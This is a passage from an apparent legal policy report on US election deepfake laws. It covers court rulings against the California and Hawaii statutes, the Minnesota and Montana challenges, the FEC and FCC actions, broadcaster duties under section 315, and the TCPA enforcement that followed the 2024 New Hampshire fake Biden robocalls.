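The final order bars California's attorney general and secretary of state, and those acting with them, from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs, which is narrower than "struck down" implies. Another satirist would have to rely on the court's reasoning, not the order. A private person who sued under the law in state court could argue that the order did not bind them, although the ruling would make such a suit risky and expensive.

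### Hawaii: a label rule for everyone

Hawaii's Act 191 came closer to the general label rule that Mendez had described. It prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive synthetic ads unless they attached a label. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down in January 2026 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of the ruling in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*.

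The act defined "advertisement" to include almost any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side, apart from small items such as bumper stickers. Even an unpaid post could count. The rule applied for about nine months of each election year, from early February until the general election.

The label had to state that the media had been manipulated by technical means and showed appearance, speech or conduct that "did not occur". In a video, it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. In audio, a speaker had to read it at the beginning and end. Anyone who made a fake from an existing recording also had to cite the original source. For a radio ad with a cloned voice, that could mean telling listeners where to find the copied recording.

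Park treated the act as a content-based restriction and applied strict scrutiny. Hawaii did not dispute that less restrictive alternatives existed, but argued that they would not work as well. Much of the case then depended on two expert witnesses.

The state's expert called political deepfakes "sticky" and "highly realistic" and testified that they can spread too quickly for a correction to catch up. The Babylon Bee's expert replied that written misinformation is also convincing, sticky and quick to spread, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced the spread of false posts. Park concluded that targeted counter-speech "appears to be a viable, less restrictive alternative".

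The reply about written misinformation helps the challengers because a state that tolerates written lies needs a reason to regulate deepfakes, but it doesn't show that corrections work against either. The evidence on fact-checking answers the state's argument more directly, though slower sharing over a whole campaign may not help a candidate much if the attack comes on the last weekend.

The experts largely agreed on public education. The state's witness accepted that better media literacy makes people more likely to spot deepfakes and less likely to believe them, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

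Hawaii also weakened its case by conceding that much of what the act restricted would already be unprotected defamation, then offering no evidence that defamation law was inadequate. The legislative history did not show that lawmakers had considered less restrictive options. A state with a stronger record might do better on this point, but it would still face Park's finding on vagueness. Speakers had to guess whether an ad posed a "risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes, and officials could decide based on their own politics.

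The Hawaii ruling threatens more laws in other states than *Kohls v. Bonta* does, because label rules are far more common than outright bans. However, neither ruling binds judges elsewhere, since both came from trial courts.

### Section 230 and the duties of platforms

AB 2655, California's other blocked law, required large platforms to remove some deceptive election deepfakes around election time and label others. Mendez ruled against it in August 2025 under a federal statute, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment.

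Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, provides that no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also overrides inconsistent state laws. A person defamed by a letter printed in a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but if a user posts the same letter on Facebook, the person can sue the user and generally not Facebook.

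Publishers decide whether to remove a post, keep it or add a notice to it, and AB 2655 took some of those decisions away from platforms. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, says it won by arguing that the law treated platforms as publishers of other people's material and substituted the state's judgment for theirs.

Section 230 does not protect a campaign from liability for an ad it made itself, because the campaign provided the information. It also does not cover television, radio or mail. A state can therefore require a sponsor to label an online ad, but it generally can't make the platform check whether the sponsor complied.

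Because Section 230 protects users as well as companies, it may also limit laws that apply to people who share a deepfake. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected a woman who had reposted another person's article. By that reasoning, Colorado could not penalize a voter who merely reposted someone else's unlabeled fake. The voter would have a weaker defense after editing the clip or adding a false caption.

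California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-6138). The opposing parties are X, the video platform Rumble, Kohls, Rickert and The Babylon Bee, according to the cover of X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) is on behalf of all of them except X. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) filed one of eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers, and it too argued that Section 230 overrides AB 2655.

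The appeal therefore concerns the platform law. Some of the same people challenged AB 2839, but that alone doesn't put the AB 2839 ruling before the appeals court. The challengers filed their briefs in March 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If the Ninth Circuit decides the case on Section 230 alone, its ruling will offer little guidance on whether a state can require campaigns to label their ads.

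Platforms now have more reason to sue before they are sued, as X did. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed an early appeal by Meta in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Meta had argued that a company has a right to appeal immediately whenever a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. After this ruling, a platform that waits for a candidate to sue it, then loses its first request for immunity, may have to go through the whole case before it can appeal.

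### Minnesota: a ban that nobody has tested

Minnesota's law is still in force, although it is stricter than Hawaii's because labeling a deepfake does not make it legal. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. Their case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, reached the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the appeals court refused on February 9, 2026, to block the law while the case continued. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for a preliminary injunction, which is an emergency measure, and the judges thought the delay undercut any claim of urgency.

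In Minnesota, Kohls's request failed for lack of standing, the requirement that a person who sues must face a real threat of injury. The state's ban covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and Kohls labels his videos as parody, so the court saw no real danger that the state would prosecute him. In California, Kohls benefited from Judge Mendez's conclusion that the state's law did cover the plaintiffs' parodies because ordinary people had mistaken them for real recordings.

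Neither of the Minnesota grounds concerns the ban's constitutionality. The ban might fare worse than Act 191 if a court reached that question, since it offers no safe harbor. But it requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, which is somewhat clearer than a "risk" of harm.

X filed a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in April 2025. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment, conflicts with Section 230 and is too vague for a platform to apply. Minnesota's use of criminal penalties should not defeat the Section 230 claim, because Section 230 makes an exception for federal criminal law but not for state criminal law. X may have more trouble showing that it is in danger of prosecution. Minnesota would have to prove that the company itself meant to injure a candidate or sway the election, which is difficult when the company only hosts the post.

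### Montana: complaints that opened the way to court

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator in Montana, could much more easily show that he was in danger. His political action committee, Accountability in State Government, sent mailers with AI-made pictures of state legislators during the 2026 primary. According to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel, some showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, a comment on a vote to raise gas taxes.

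Three candidates complained to Montana's commissioner of political practices. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, the commissioner agreed on the eve of the August hearing that the mailers were satire and said the complaints should be dropped. Bartel's lawyers accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling.

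On September 16, Judge Susan Watters barred the commissioner and the attorney general from enforcing Montana's AI campaign ad law against Bartel and the committee. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that Watters found Bartel and the committee's fear of enforcement legitimate because of the primary complaints and the commissioner's actions. A procedure that makes it easy for opponents to complain also gives challengers evidence of a threat of enforcement, which Kohls lacked in Minnesota.

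In a preliminary ruling, Judge Watters found only that Montana's deepfake law "likely" violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Other Montana campaigns still had to label their deepfakes for the November election.

The Montana case is a warning for legislators because the act already had several features that should make a law safer. It covered only people working in an official election capacity, applied for a limited period and let sponsors publish if they added a label. State senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored the act, defended it in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*, saying it "just requires disclosure".

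The act covered deepfakes made with intent to injure the reputation of a candidate or party, or "otherwise deceive a voter". It therefore applied less clearly to flattering fakes than to hostile ones, and Bartel's lawyers argued that it discriminated by viewpoint. They also objected to the state's wording for the label.

### The case for the states

The states lost these cases because of the means they chose, not their purpose. Judge Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes, and Supreme Court precedent recognizes a state's interest in protecting voters from confusion. A narrower law could rely on those interests.

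Speed matters most to the states' argument. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* warns that AI can spread false depictions of candidates "at scale and with unprecedented speed". A correction has to reach the people who saw the fake, and some may have voted by then. A label reaches them with the ad. Neither a fact-check nor a defamation suit can do that, so the judges' alternatives are not full substitutes for a label, even if they do some good. The states would still have to show that labels work.

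Montana's legislators also compared a deepfake to "forcing a person to say or do something". The comparison turns the compelled-speech argument against the challengers, since a deepfake makes a candidate appear to say words they never agreed to say. It isn't a complete answer because the First Amendment restrains governments, not rival campaigns. But it helps explain why a faked recording might deserve different treatment from a written lie, because the listener believes the candidate is the source.

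The states' strongest argument in court is probably the comparison with campaign-finance disclosure. A label removes nothing from the ad, and the sponsor can still argue that the content is fair. If the state may require an ad to name its sponsor because voters can use that fact to judge the message, it is not obvious why the state may not also require the ad to disclose that its pictures are synthetic. Challengers can reasonably reply that a sponsor's name is neutral, while "this video has been manipulated" prompts the audience to distrust what follows.

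Mendez considered compulsory labels on jokes, and Park considered a rule that extended far beyond campaigns, so neither had to choose between these positions for an ordinary campaign attack ad.

### Which drafting choices look safer

The rulings suggest several ways to reduce the risk, though most would also let some deceptive material through:

| Drafting choice | Objection it would answer | What the law would give up |
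|---|---|---|
| Cover only campaigns, parties and committees | The law burdens ordinary speakers and comedians | Fakes by anonymous users and unofficial supporters |
| Cover only paid ads | The label is unlike a campaign-finance notice | Videos that a campaign posts for free |
| Cover flattering and hostile fakes alike | The law favors one viewpoint | Little, but more sponsors would need labels |
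| Exempt satire without requiring a label | The state is compelling comedians to speak | Deceptive ads that sponsors present as jokes |
| Require a short label of modest size | The label crowds out the message | Viewers who overlook a small notice |
| Require proof of actual harm | The law is vague and punishes speculative harm | Fakes whose effect on the vote nobody can prove |
| Let only the depicted candidate sue | Strangers and opponents can bring malicious suits | Cases in which the candidate can't afford to sue |

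Requiring proof of harm would weaken a label rule more than the other choices would, because a label is useful before anyone is harmed, and it is almost impossible to prove afterward that one ad changed an election. Such a requirement suits claims for damages better than a duty to disclose.

The length of the label is easier to adjust. Judge Mendez cited a Ninth Circuit ruling against a San Francisco health warning that would have taken up 20 percent of an ad for sugary drinks. Colorado's two spoken notices would fill nearly half of a 30-second radio spot, and New York's about 13 percent. Colorado is outside the Ninth Circuit, and the San Francisco ruling concerned soda ads rather than campaign ads, but a judge looking for an undue burden would find one more easily in Colorado's law than in New York's. Colorado also requires the on-screen notice to match the size of the largest other text,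 a rule that resembles the provisions that failed in California and Hawaii.

Oregon's act looks safer on several of these points. It applies to campaign communications, sets no type size, exempts satire and leaves enforcement to state officials. California's AB 2355 also looks safer in some ways. It covers only political committees, which already have to put notices on their ads, and its label mentions AI use without accusing the sponsor of deception. No court has confirmed that these choices are enough in either state, and Montana's experience suggests that limiting a law to official campaigns will not by itself protect it in court.

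States have less freedom to ban deepfakes than to require labels on them. Mendez pointed to one kind of falsehood that a state could probably prohibit, a false statement about the time, date, place or manner of voting. A judge can check such a statement against the official calendar without deciding whether a political attack is fair. Hawaii already prohibits knowingly spreading these falsehoods, with or without AI. Such a ban would cover almost none of the attack ads that prompted the deepfake laws.

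## Federal rules for campaign ads and broadcasters

Congress could replace the state laws with one national rule but has not. The FEC and the FCC both considered acting on AI in campaign ads in 2024, but neither requires a label today. The FEC's rules for internet ads do require the payer's name and a statement of whether a candidate authorized the ad (Sridhar, 2026, *The AI Election Ad Surge*). Voters can learn from this notice who is behind an ad, but not whether the person on screen is real.

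### The FEC's decision not to write a rule

In July 2023 Public Citizen asked the FEC to declare that the federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The request drew more than 2,000 public comments. On September 19, 2024, the commission voted three to one, with two abstentions, against starting a rulemaking, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, published by the American Association of Political Consultants.

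The commissioners instead adopted an interpretive rule, which explains how they read existing law. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the ban as "technology neutral", so it applies to AI-assisted media just as it does to forged signatures.

Federal law bars candidates and their agents from purporting to speak, write or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. It also bars anyone from raising money by falsely claiming to represent a candidate or party. A scammer who cloned a senator's voice to ask for donations would break the fundraising ban. A candidate who sent voters a cloned-voice message that seemed to come from the opponent's campaign would probably break the impersonation ban.

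The impersonation ban fits ordinary attack ads less well. It does not cover independent groups, which pay for many of the harshest ads. Even when a candidate sponsors the ad, if the ad says so, it arguably doesn't claim to speak for the opponent, although it shows a fake of the opponent speaking. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, disagreed in the group's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, arguing that the FEC's authority "applies exactly to deepfakes". The commission left the question to individual cases.

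Two Democratic commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard, called the result "an important and bipartisan step" in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. It was a small step, since the FEC (2024) stated that the interpretive rule does not bind the commission or the public and creates no new duties. The rule mainly weakens the defense that an older statute cannot apply to AI. A sponsor whose deepfake falls outside the two bans still does not have to label it.

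### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC then lost the power to decide cases. It has six seats and needs at least four votes to make policy or take enforcement action. After two resignations and President Trump's firing of the Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub, it fell below four members on May 1, 2025. Another resignation that October left two commissioners, both Democrats. The Congressional Research Service counts this as the fourth loss of a quorum in the agency's history. The earlier three lasted between six and nine months.

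Without a quorum, the FEC could not investigate suspected violations, issue fines, write rules or give formal legal guidance, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). In the FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), its lawyers told a court that the commission could not authorize them to defend a lawsuit against it. The FEC lacked a quorum for the whole midterm campaign, so a candidate who complained that a rival's deepfake was fraudulent had no chance of a ruling before the vote.

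By December the FEC's backlog exceeded 300 enforcement matters, and about a third were nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the commission in February. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on December 1 in a party-line vote, and the full Senate was due to vote on December 7.

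Confirming the nominees would give the FEC exactly four members, two from each party, so every enforcement decision would have to be unanimous. The commission often deadlocked along party lines even with more members. A new rule on AI would face the same obstacle.

### The FCC's proposal for radio and television

The FCC instead tried to put the duty on stations. In July 2024 it voted three to two, along party lines, to propose an AI notice for political ads, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal covered radio and television stations, as well as cable and satellite operators for the channels they control. It applied to ads for federal, state and local candidates and to ads about political issues.

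Under the procedure in the Federal Register (2024), when a station agreed to run an ad, it would tell the buyer about the disclosure rule and ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content. The station could rely on the buyer's answer. If the buyer said yes, the station would announce this on the air immediately before or during the ad.

Radio stations would have read a fixed 14-word sentence saying that artificial intelligence had generated the message "in whole or in part". Reading it takes five to six seconds, compared with 14 seconds for Colorado's two readings, and a station could have read it before the ad so that it didn't use up the sponsor's time. Television stations could have either read the sentence or shown it for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4 percent of the picture's height.

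The station would also have put a notice in its online political file, the public record of who asks to buy political airtime. Reporters and rival campaigns could then have checked which ads used AI without seeing or hearing them air.

The proposed definition was broad, covering any image, audio or video generated by a "machine-based system" that depicted a person, event or situation, including synthetic voices that merely sound human. An upbeat ad with a synthetic narrator would have carried the same notice as an ad with a fabricated confession. FIRE (2024), which later filed a brief against California's platform law, argued that such notices were likely to mislead. This is a fair point, because viewers could not have told from the notice whether the AI content mattered.

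FIRE also predicted that political opponents would manipulate the complaint process. The FCC had left open what a station should do if an ad's buyer denied using AI but a "credible third party" said otherwise. If the commission had required the station to add the notice, campaigns would have had a reason to report their rivals' genuine ads.

Other objections concerned the FCC's powers. The proposal relied mainly on the commission's general authority to make rules in the public interest, which the FCC conceded did not extend to cable operators. Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, said the plan would "sow chaos" and intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction, according to Radio World's *FCC Proposal to Regulate AI-Generated Political Ads Gets the Go-Ahead*. The FCC replied that the FEC does not oversee stations and has no authority over state and local races. This answered the charge of overlap well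 but did not show that Congress had given the FCC the power it wanted to use.

Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted against the FCC's proposal, objected to new controls "at the eleventh hour" of the 2024 campaign (Carr 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*). He also argued that the FCC was "legally powerless" to treat all media alike because its authority covers broadcast, cable and satellite but not online ads (S&P Global 2024). Broadcasters and film studios feared that advertisers would move to services with no disclosure rule. The proposal would not have required a notice on the NRSC's Talarico video, which appeared online.

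The FCC never adopted the proposed disclosure rule. Brendan Carr became chairman in January 2025 and, in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), celebrated the removal of roughly 1,274 FCC rule provisions in a year. The FCC is unlikely to revive the proposal under Carr.

### Why stations cannot edit a candidate's ad

Stations have much less control over candidates' ads than over other advertising. Under section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, a station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer equal opportunities to the others in that race, and it has "no power of censorship" over what the candidates broadcast. A related provision requires stations to sell reasonable amounts of time to federal candidates.

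In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a station may not cut a candidate's words because they may be defamatory. It also held that the station is not liable for those words, even under state law, since it has no right to remove them. The case began when WDAY, a North Dakota station, aired a speech in which the Senate candidate A. C. Townley accused his opponents and a farmers' organization of plotting to set up a "Communist Farmers Union Soviet". The organization sued both Townley and the station for libel.

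A state deepfake law can put a station in WDAY's position. Suppose a candidate for governor delivers an unlabeled ad that clones the opponent's voice. If state law penalizes anyone who airs it, the station breaks that law by running the ad and breaks federal law by rejecting or changing it. The law firm Brooks Pierce warned in *With Election Season in Full Swing, Many States Legislate on Deepfakes* (2024) that several state laws could be read this way. Federal law would prevail, but the station might first have to defend itself in court.

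Most states therefore exempt broadcasters in some form. Idaho and Alabama expressly protect stations airing ads that fall under section 315, and Minnesota's narrow exemption has the same effect. Mississippi's exemption is broader and covers any station paid to run the material. New Mexico exempts a paid station only if it has a policy requiring labels on deepfakes and gives that policy to advertisers.

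Some states expect stations to make a good-faith effort to check for deepfakes. This is harder to reconcile with section 315, because a station that found a deepfake in a candidate's ad still could not refuse to run it. In 2024, Brooks Pierce cited New York's law as an example and doubted that stations could detect convincing fakes in the short time before an ad runs.

Section 315 restricts the station but does not protect the candidate who made the ad, so a state can still require the candidate to label it and penalize the candidate for failing to. The station can then air the ad as delivered.

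Section 315 also gives stations no immunity for ads from party committees, super PACs and other outside groups. A station can reject those ads, and may be liable if it keeps running one after learning that it is false. The Broadcast Law Blog cites a suit by Evan McMullin, an independent Senate candidate in Utah, against stations that kept airing an ad with a misleadingly edited interview. McMullin had accused some elements of the Republican Party of racism, but the edit made it sound as if he meant all Republicans. That edit did not require AI, but voice cloning will give stations more such complaints to judge, often within days of an election.

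### The bills in Congress

On May 15, 2024, the Senate Rules Committee advanced two bipartisan bills. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required a notice on political ads containing AI-generated content. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer wanted to pass legislation before the November election. Minority Leader Mitch McConnell reportedly feared that broad bills would lead to censorship.

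*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections* (Hooshidary and Kuckuk, 2024) summarizes the House versions of both bills, along with narrower proposals by House members. One of the narrower proposals would make it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to distribute paid political messages containing deceptive AI audio. Another targets the use of AI to defraud people of their right to vote. The House version of the transparency bill would also require campaigns to report their use of AI, and the type of tool, to the FEC.

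None of these bills became law. The Senate bill proposing a national ban would have faced many of the objections that defeated California's AB 2839, since the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. The other Senate bill, which required notices only on paid ads, would have been easier to defend as campaign-finance disclosure. Congress, unlike the states, could also let stations reject or label a candidate's deepfake despite section 315.

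### Whether federal law overrides the state labels

The Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Read literally, those words would cancel every state label rule for ads about candidates for Congress or president. The FEC's narrower regulation displaces state rules on registering federal committees, reporting their finances, and limiting contributions and spending, but leaves states free to punish voting fraud and similar offenses. It does not mention labels for synthetic media.

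Precedent is mixed on whether federal campaign law overrides state law. In a 2012 advisory opinion, the FEC concluded that federal law displaced New Hampshire's disclosure requirements for certain political polling calls about federal candidates. In *WinRed v. Ellison* (2023), however, the Eighth Circuit held that federal campaign law did not stop Minnesota from using its consumer-protection law to investigate a Republican fundraising platform. A required notice on campaign ads looks more like the New Hampshire rule, while a ban on deceptive fakes, such as Minnesota's, looks more like consumer protection.

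States' best First Amendment argument for AI labels is that the labels resemble notices of who paid for an ad. But the closer the resemblance, the easier it is to argue that federal campaign law preempts state label rules. Courts in California, Hawaii and Montana ruled on grounds other than preemption. The FEC could not give its view in an advisory opinion because it lacked a quorum. Louisiana's ad rule avoids the problem by excluding federal candidates.

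Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the FCC's chairman to begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order describes a standard for "AI models", which suggests duties on the companies that build them more than on campaigns that buy ads, although Media Confidential (2025), a radio-industry blog, took the standard to concern political advertising in particular.

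Election label laws could still become targets. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI "developers or deployers" to disclose information, and a campaign that uses a cloned voice might count as a deployer. Trump also asked for draft legislation to override state AI laws. The listed exceptions included child safety and state governments' own use of AI, but not election deepfakes. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so sponsors still have to comply with state rules until a court or Congress acts. Carr, whom the order asked to consider the standard, would also face an objection from his own 2024 dissent, which argued that the FCC has no authority over online ads.

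Congress could override the state laws by statute, and the effect would depend mostly on how the statute defined the laws it covered. A bill limited to state regulation of model developers would not affect Colorado's and New York's label rules, because those rules apply to people who distribute ads. A bill covering all state regulation of AI systems could override them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium of the broader kind, with an exception for laws that carry criminal penalties. Under that wording, the criminal bans in Minnesota and Texas would have been more likely to survive than New York's civil label rule, although a ban restricts far more speech than a label does. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

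Even a broad statute might not completely override New York's rule. The rule's definition covers realistic fakes made by any technological means, so the state could argue that the rule still applied to footage altered with ordinary editing software.

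## Robocalls that use AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a federal law, already restricts synthetic voices in phone calls on any subject. Eighteen days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC confirmed that the law covers AI voices.

### The New Hampshire calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states, commissioned the calls. One of his clients was Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but Kramer and the Phillips campaign both said the campaign had not known about them. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer, reconstructs the weekend from emails, text messages and an interview with him.

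Shortly before 9 a.m. on January 20, 2024, Kramer emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. Kramer had included the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's signature catchphrase. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two recordings in Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

The message said that voting in Tuesday's primary would only help Republicans and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.

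Kramer then sent the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that delivers recorded messages by phone. The company was to start calling at 6:15 on Sunday evening and play the message to people who answered and to voicemail. Kramer had talked of about 25,000 calls, but the company had made 9,581 when it stopped at 7:12 p.m.

Kramer chose as the caller ID the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. He found the number in FEC filings, and wanted a local one because people are more likely to answer it. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a sentence telling listeners to call the same number to stop further calls. The former chair was out at dinner when strangers began calling, and reported the calls to the state attorney general's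 office the next morning.

### How investigators traced the calls

A false caller ID changes only the number that appears on the recipient's phone. Each company that carries a call has a record of who passed the call to it, so investigators can trace the call back from company to company. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace such a call, according to the magician's sworn statement.

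The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies that the FCC has registered for this work, traced some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle them. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life said that Voice Broadcasting, a company with the same owners, had used its equipment, and that Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client.

On February 6, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told other carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. Life's answer to the FCC's subpoena is dated the next day, so investigators had Kramer's name about two weeks after the primary. The public learned it on February 23, when the magician spoke to NBC News. The tracing succeeded, but too late to help anyone who had stayed home on primary day.

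### The fine, the trial and the lawsuit

In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. The agency counted only the 3,000 calls it had verified, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because of the seriousness of the offense. Kramer did not contest the proposed fine. One commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented.

The FCC imposed the fine under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. It treated the cloned Biden voice only as evidence of Kramer's intent, and a human imitation could have served as the same evidence. The law would not have applied if Kramer had used his own number.

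Lingo's case also concerned caller ID. FCC rules require the carrier that originates a call to attach a digital signature showing other carriers how far it can vouch for the number. The FCC first sought $2 million from Lingo, and in August 2024 the company agreed to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024). Lingo also promised to check its customers more thoroughly and follow the signature rules strictly.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of all 22, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer admitted arranging the calls but testified that he meant to warn the public about AI. He also argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee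 had not authorized the vote, and Biden was not on the ballot, although the national convention later seated the state's delegates. It is unclear from the verdict which argument, if either, persuaded the jury.

The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call sued Kramer and the three companies in March 2024. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared in court, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant does not respond. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge proposed $7,500 for each voter. Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the proposal in November 2025 and barred Kramer from similar conduct anywhere in the country.

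All three voters had realized the call was fake and voted anyway. They could still recover money because the statutes they relied on set fixed damages for an unlawful call, whether or not it fools anyone.

The decision is a weaker precedent than the "critical precedent" the League's legal director called it, because the court had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations once Kramer defaulted. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the Voting Rights Act's ban on voter intimidation, a point on which courts disagree.

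In December 2025, Kramer told a reporter that he would pay neither the $22,500 judgment nor the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He said he had not responded to the suit because he "was already acquitted on 22 counts". An acquittal does not block a civil claim, which requires less proof. The plaintiffs would still have to enforce the judgment, and the Justice Department is responsible for collecting unpaid FCC fines.

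### What the TCPA requires of a political call

Congress wrote the TCPA mainly to protect people from unwanted calls. The act covers calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but doesn't define either term. A cloned message saved as an audio file is prerecorded no matter how the sound was made, so the act applied to Kramer's message before the FCC ruled on AI. In 2023 the commission used the act to impose a fine of about $5.1 million over robocalls meant to discourage voting in the 2020 election, and that case did not depend on a cloned voice.

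A caller who uses an AI voice to call a mobile phone needs the recipient's "prior express consent", except in an emergency. That consent must be in writing if the call advertises or sells something. A campaign call that only asks for a vote does neither, so spoken consent should be enough.

Landlines have weaker protection against political calls than mobile phones do. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires consent for recorded calls to both, but it lets the FCC exempt landline calls "not made for a commercial purpose", and the FCC has done so. A campaign can therefore send a recorded message to a landline without asking first. The TRACED Act of 2019 requires any such exemption to limit how many calls one caller can make to the same person. For mobile phones, the FCC can exempt only calls that are free to the recipient, a condition that mattered more when people paid for incoming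 minutes.

On either kind of phone, the message must begin by clearly identifying the person or organization responsible for the call, and it must give that caller's telephone number. Kramer's message did not identify who was responsible, and the number it gave belonged to someone uninvolved.

Under the TCPA, a person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 per violation, and the court can triple that amount if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. Three New Hampshire voters sued Kramer and won $7,500 each, of which $1,500 came from the TCPA and the rest from two state laws on campaign messages. If all 9,581 calls had violated the TCPA and every recipient had sued, Kramer would have owed between $4.8 million and $14.4 million. The act is a much weaker deterrent when so few recipients sue.

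Kramer might have reduced the award further if he had appeared in court and argued that his calls were exempt. The voters brought their TCPA claim under the provision on home lines, which has an exemption for noncommercial calls. The magistrate judge's report mentions that exemptions exist but does not discuss whether Kramer's calls qualified. A campaign facing a similar suit would almost certainly raise the exemption.

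### The ruling of February 8, 2024

The FCC asked for comments on AI and robocalls in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. It did so in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which took effect on release. The commission reasoned that cloned voices are "artificial" because "a person is not speaking them", which is also true of synthetic voices that imitate nobody in particular.

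In its 2024 ruling, the FCC also rejected the idea that software able to hold a conversation is equivalent to a live agent, an argument that companies selling AI callers might have made. It applied the reasoning of its 2020 decision on soundboards, systems in which a human operator listens to the person called and clicks on recorded replies. The FCC had held that soundboard calls use a prerecorded voice even though an operator is present.

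The FCC's ruling does not ban AI voices in robocalls, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out. A campaign can use them to call anyone who has given the right consent, and can call landlines under the exemption. The headline of the FCC's press release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstated the ruling.

The ruling also does not require callers to say that the voice is AI. The FCC argued that the consent requirement gives people the right to refuse these calls or, if they receive them, the knowledge to be cautious. That may be true of someone who remembers agreeing to automated calls, but a voter who ticked a box on a party's website two years ago has no particular reason to doubt that a senator recorded the message.

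The TCPA also does not protect the person whose voice is cloned. If voters have agreed to a campaign's robocalls, the campaign can play them a clone of its opponent's voice without the opponent's permission and without violating the consent rule. State deepfake laws may still forbid the message or require a label, and the opponent may have a defamation claim.

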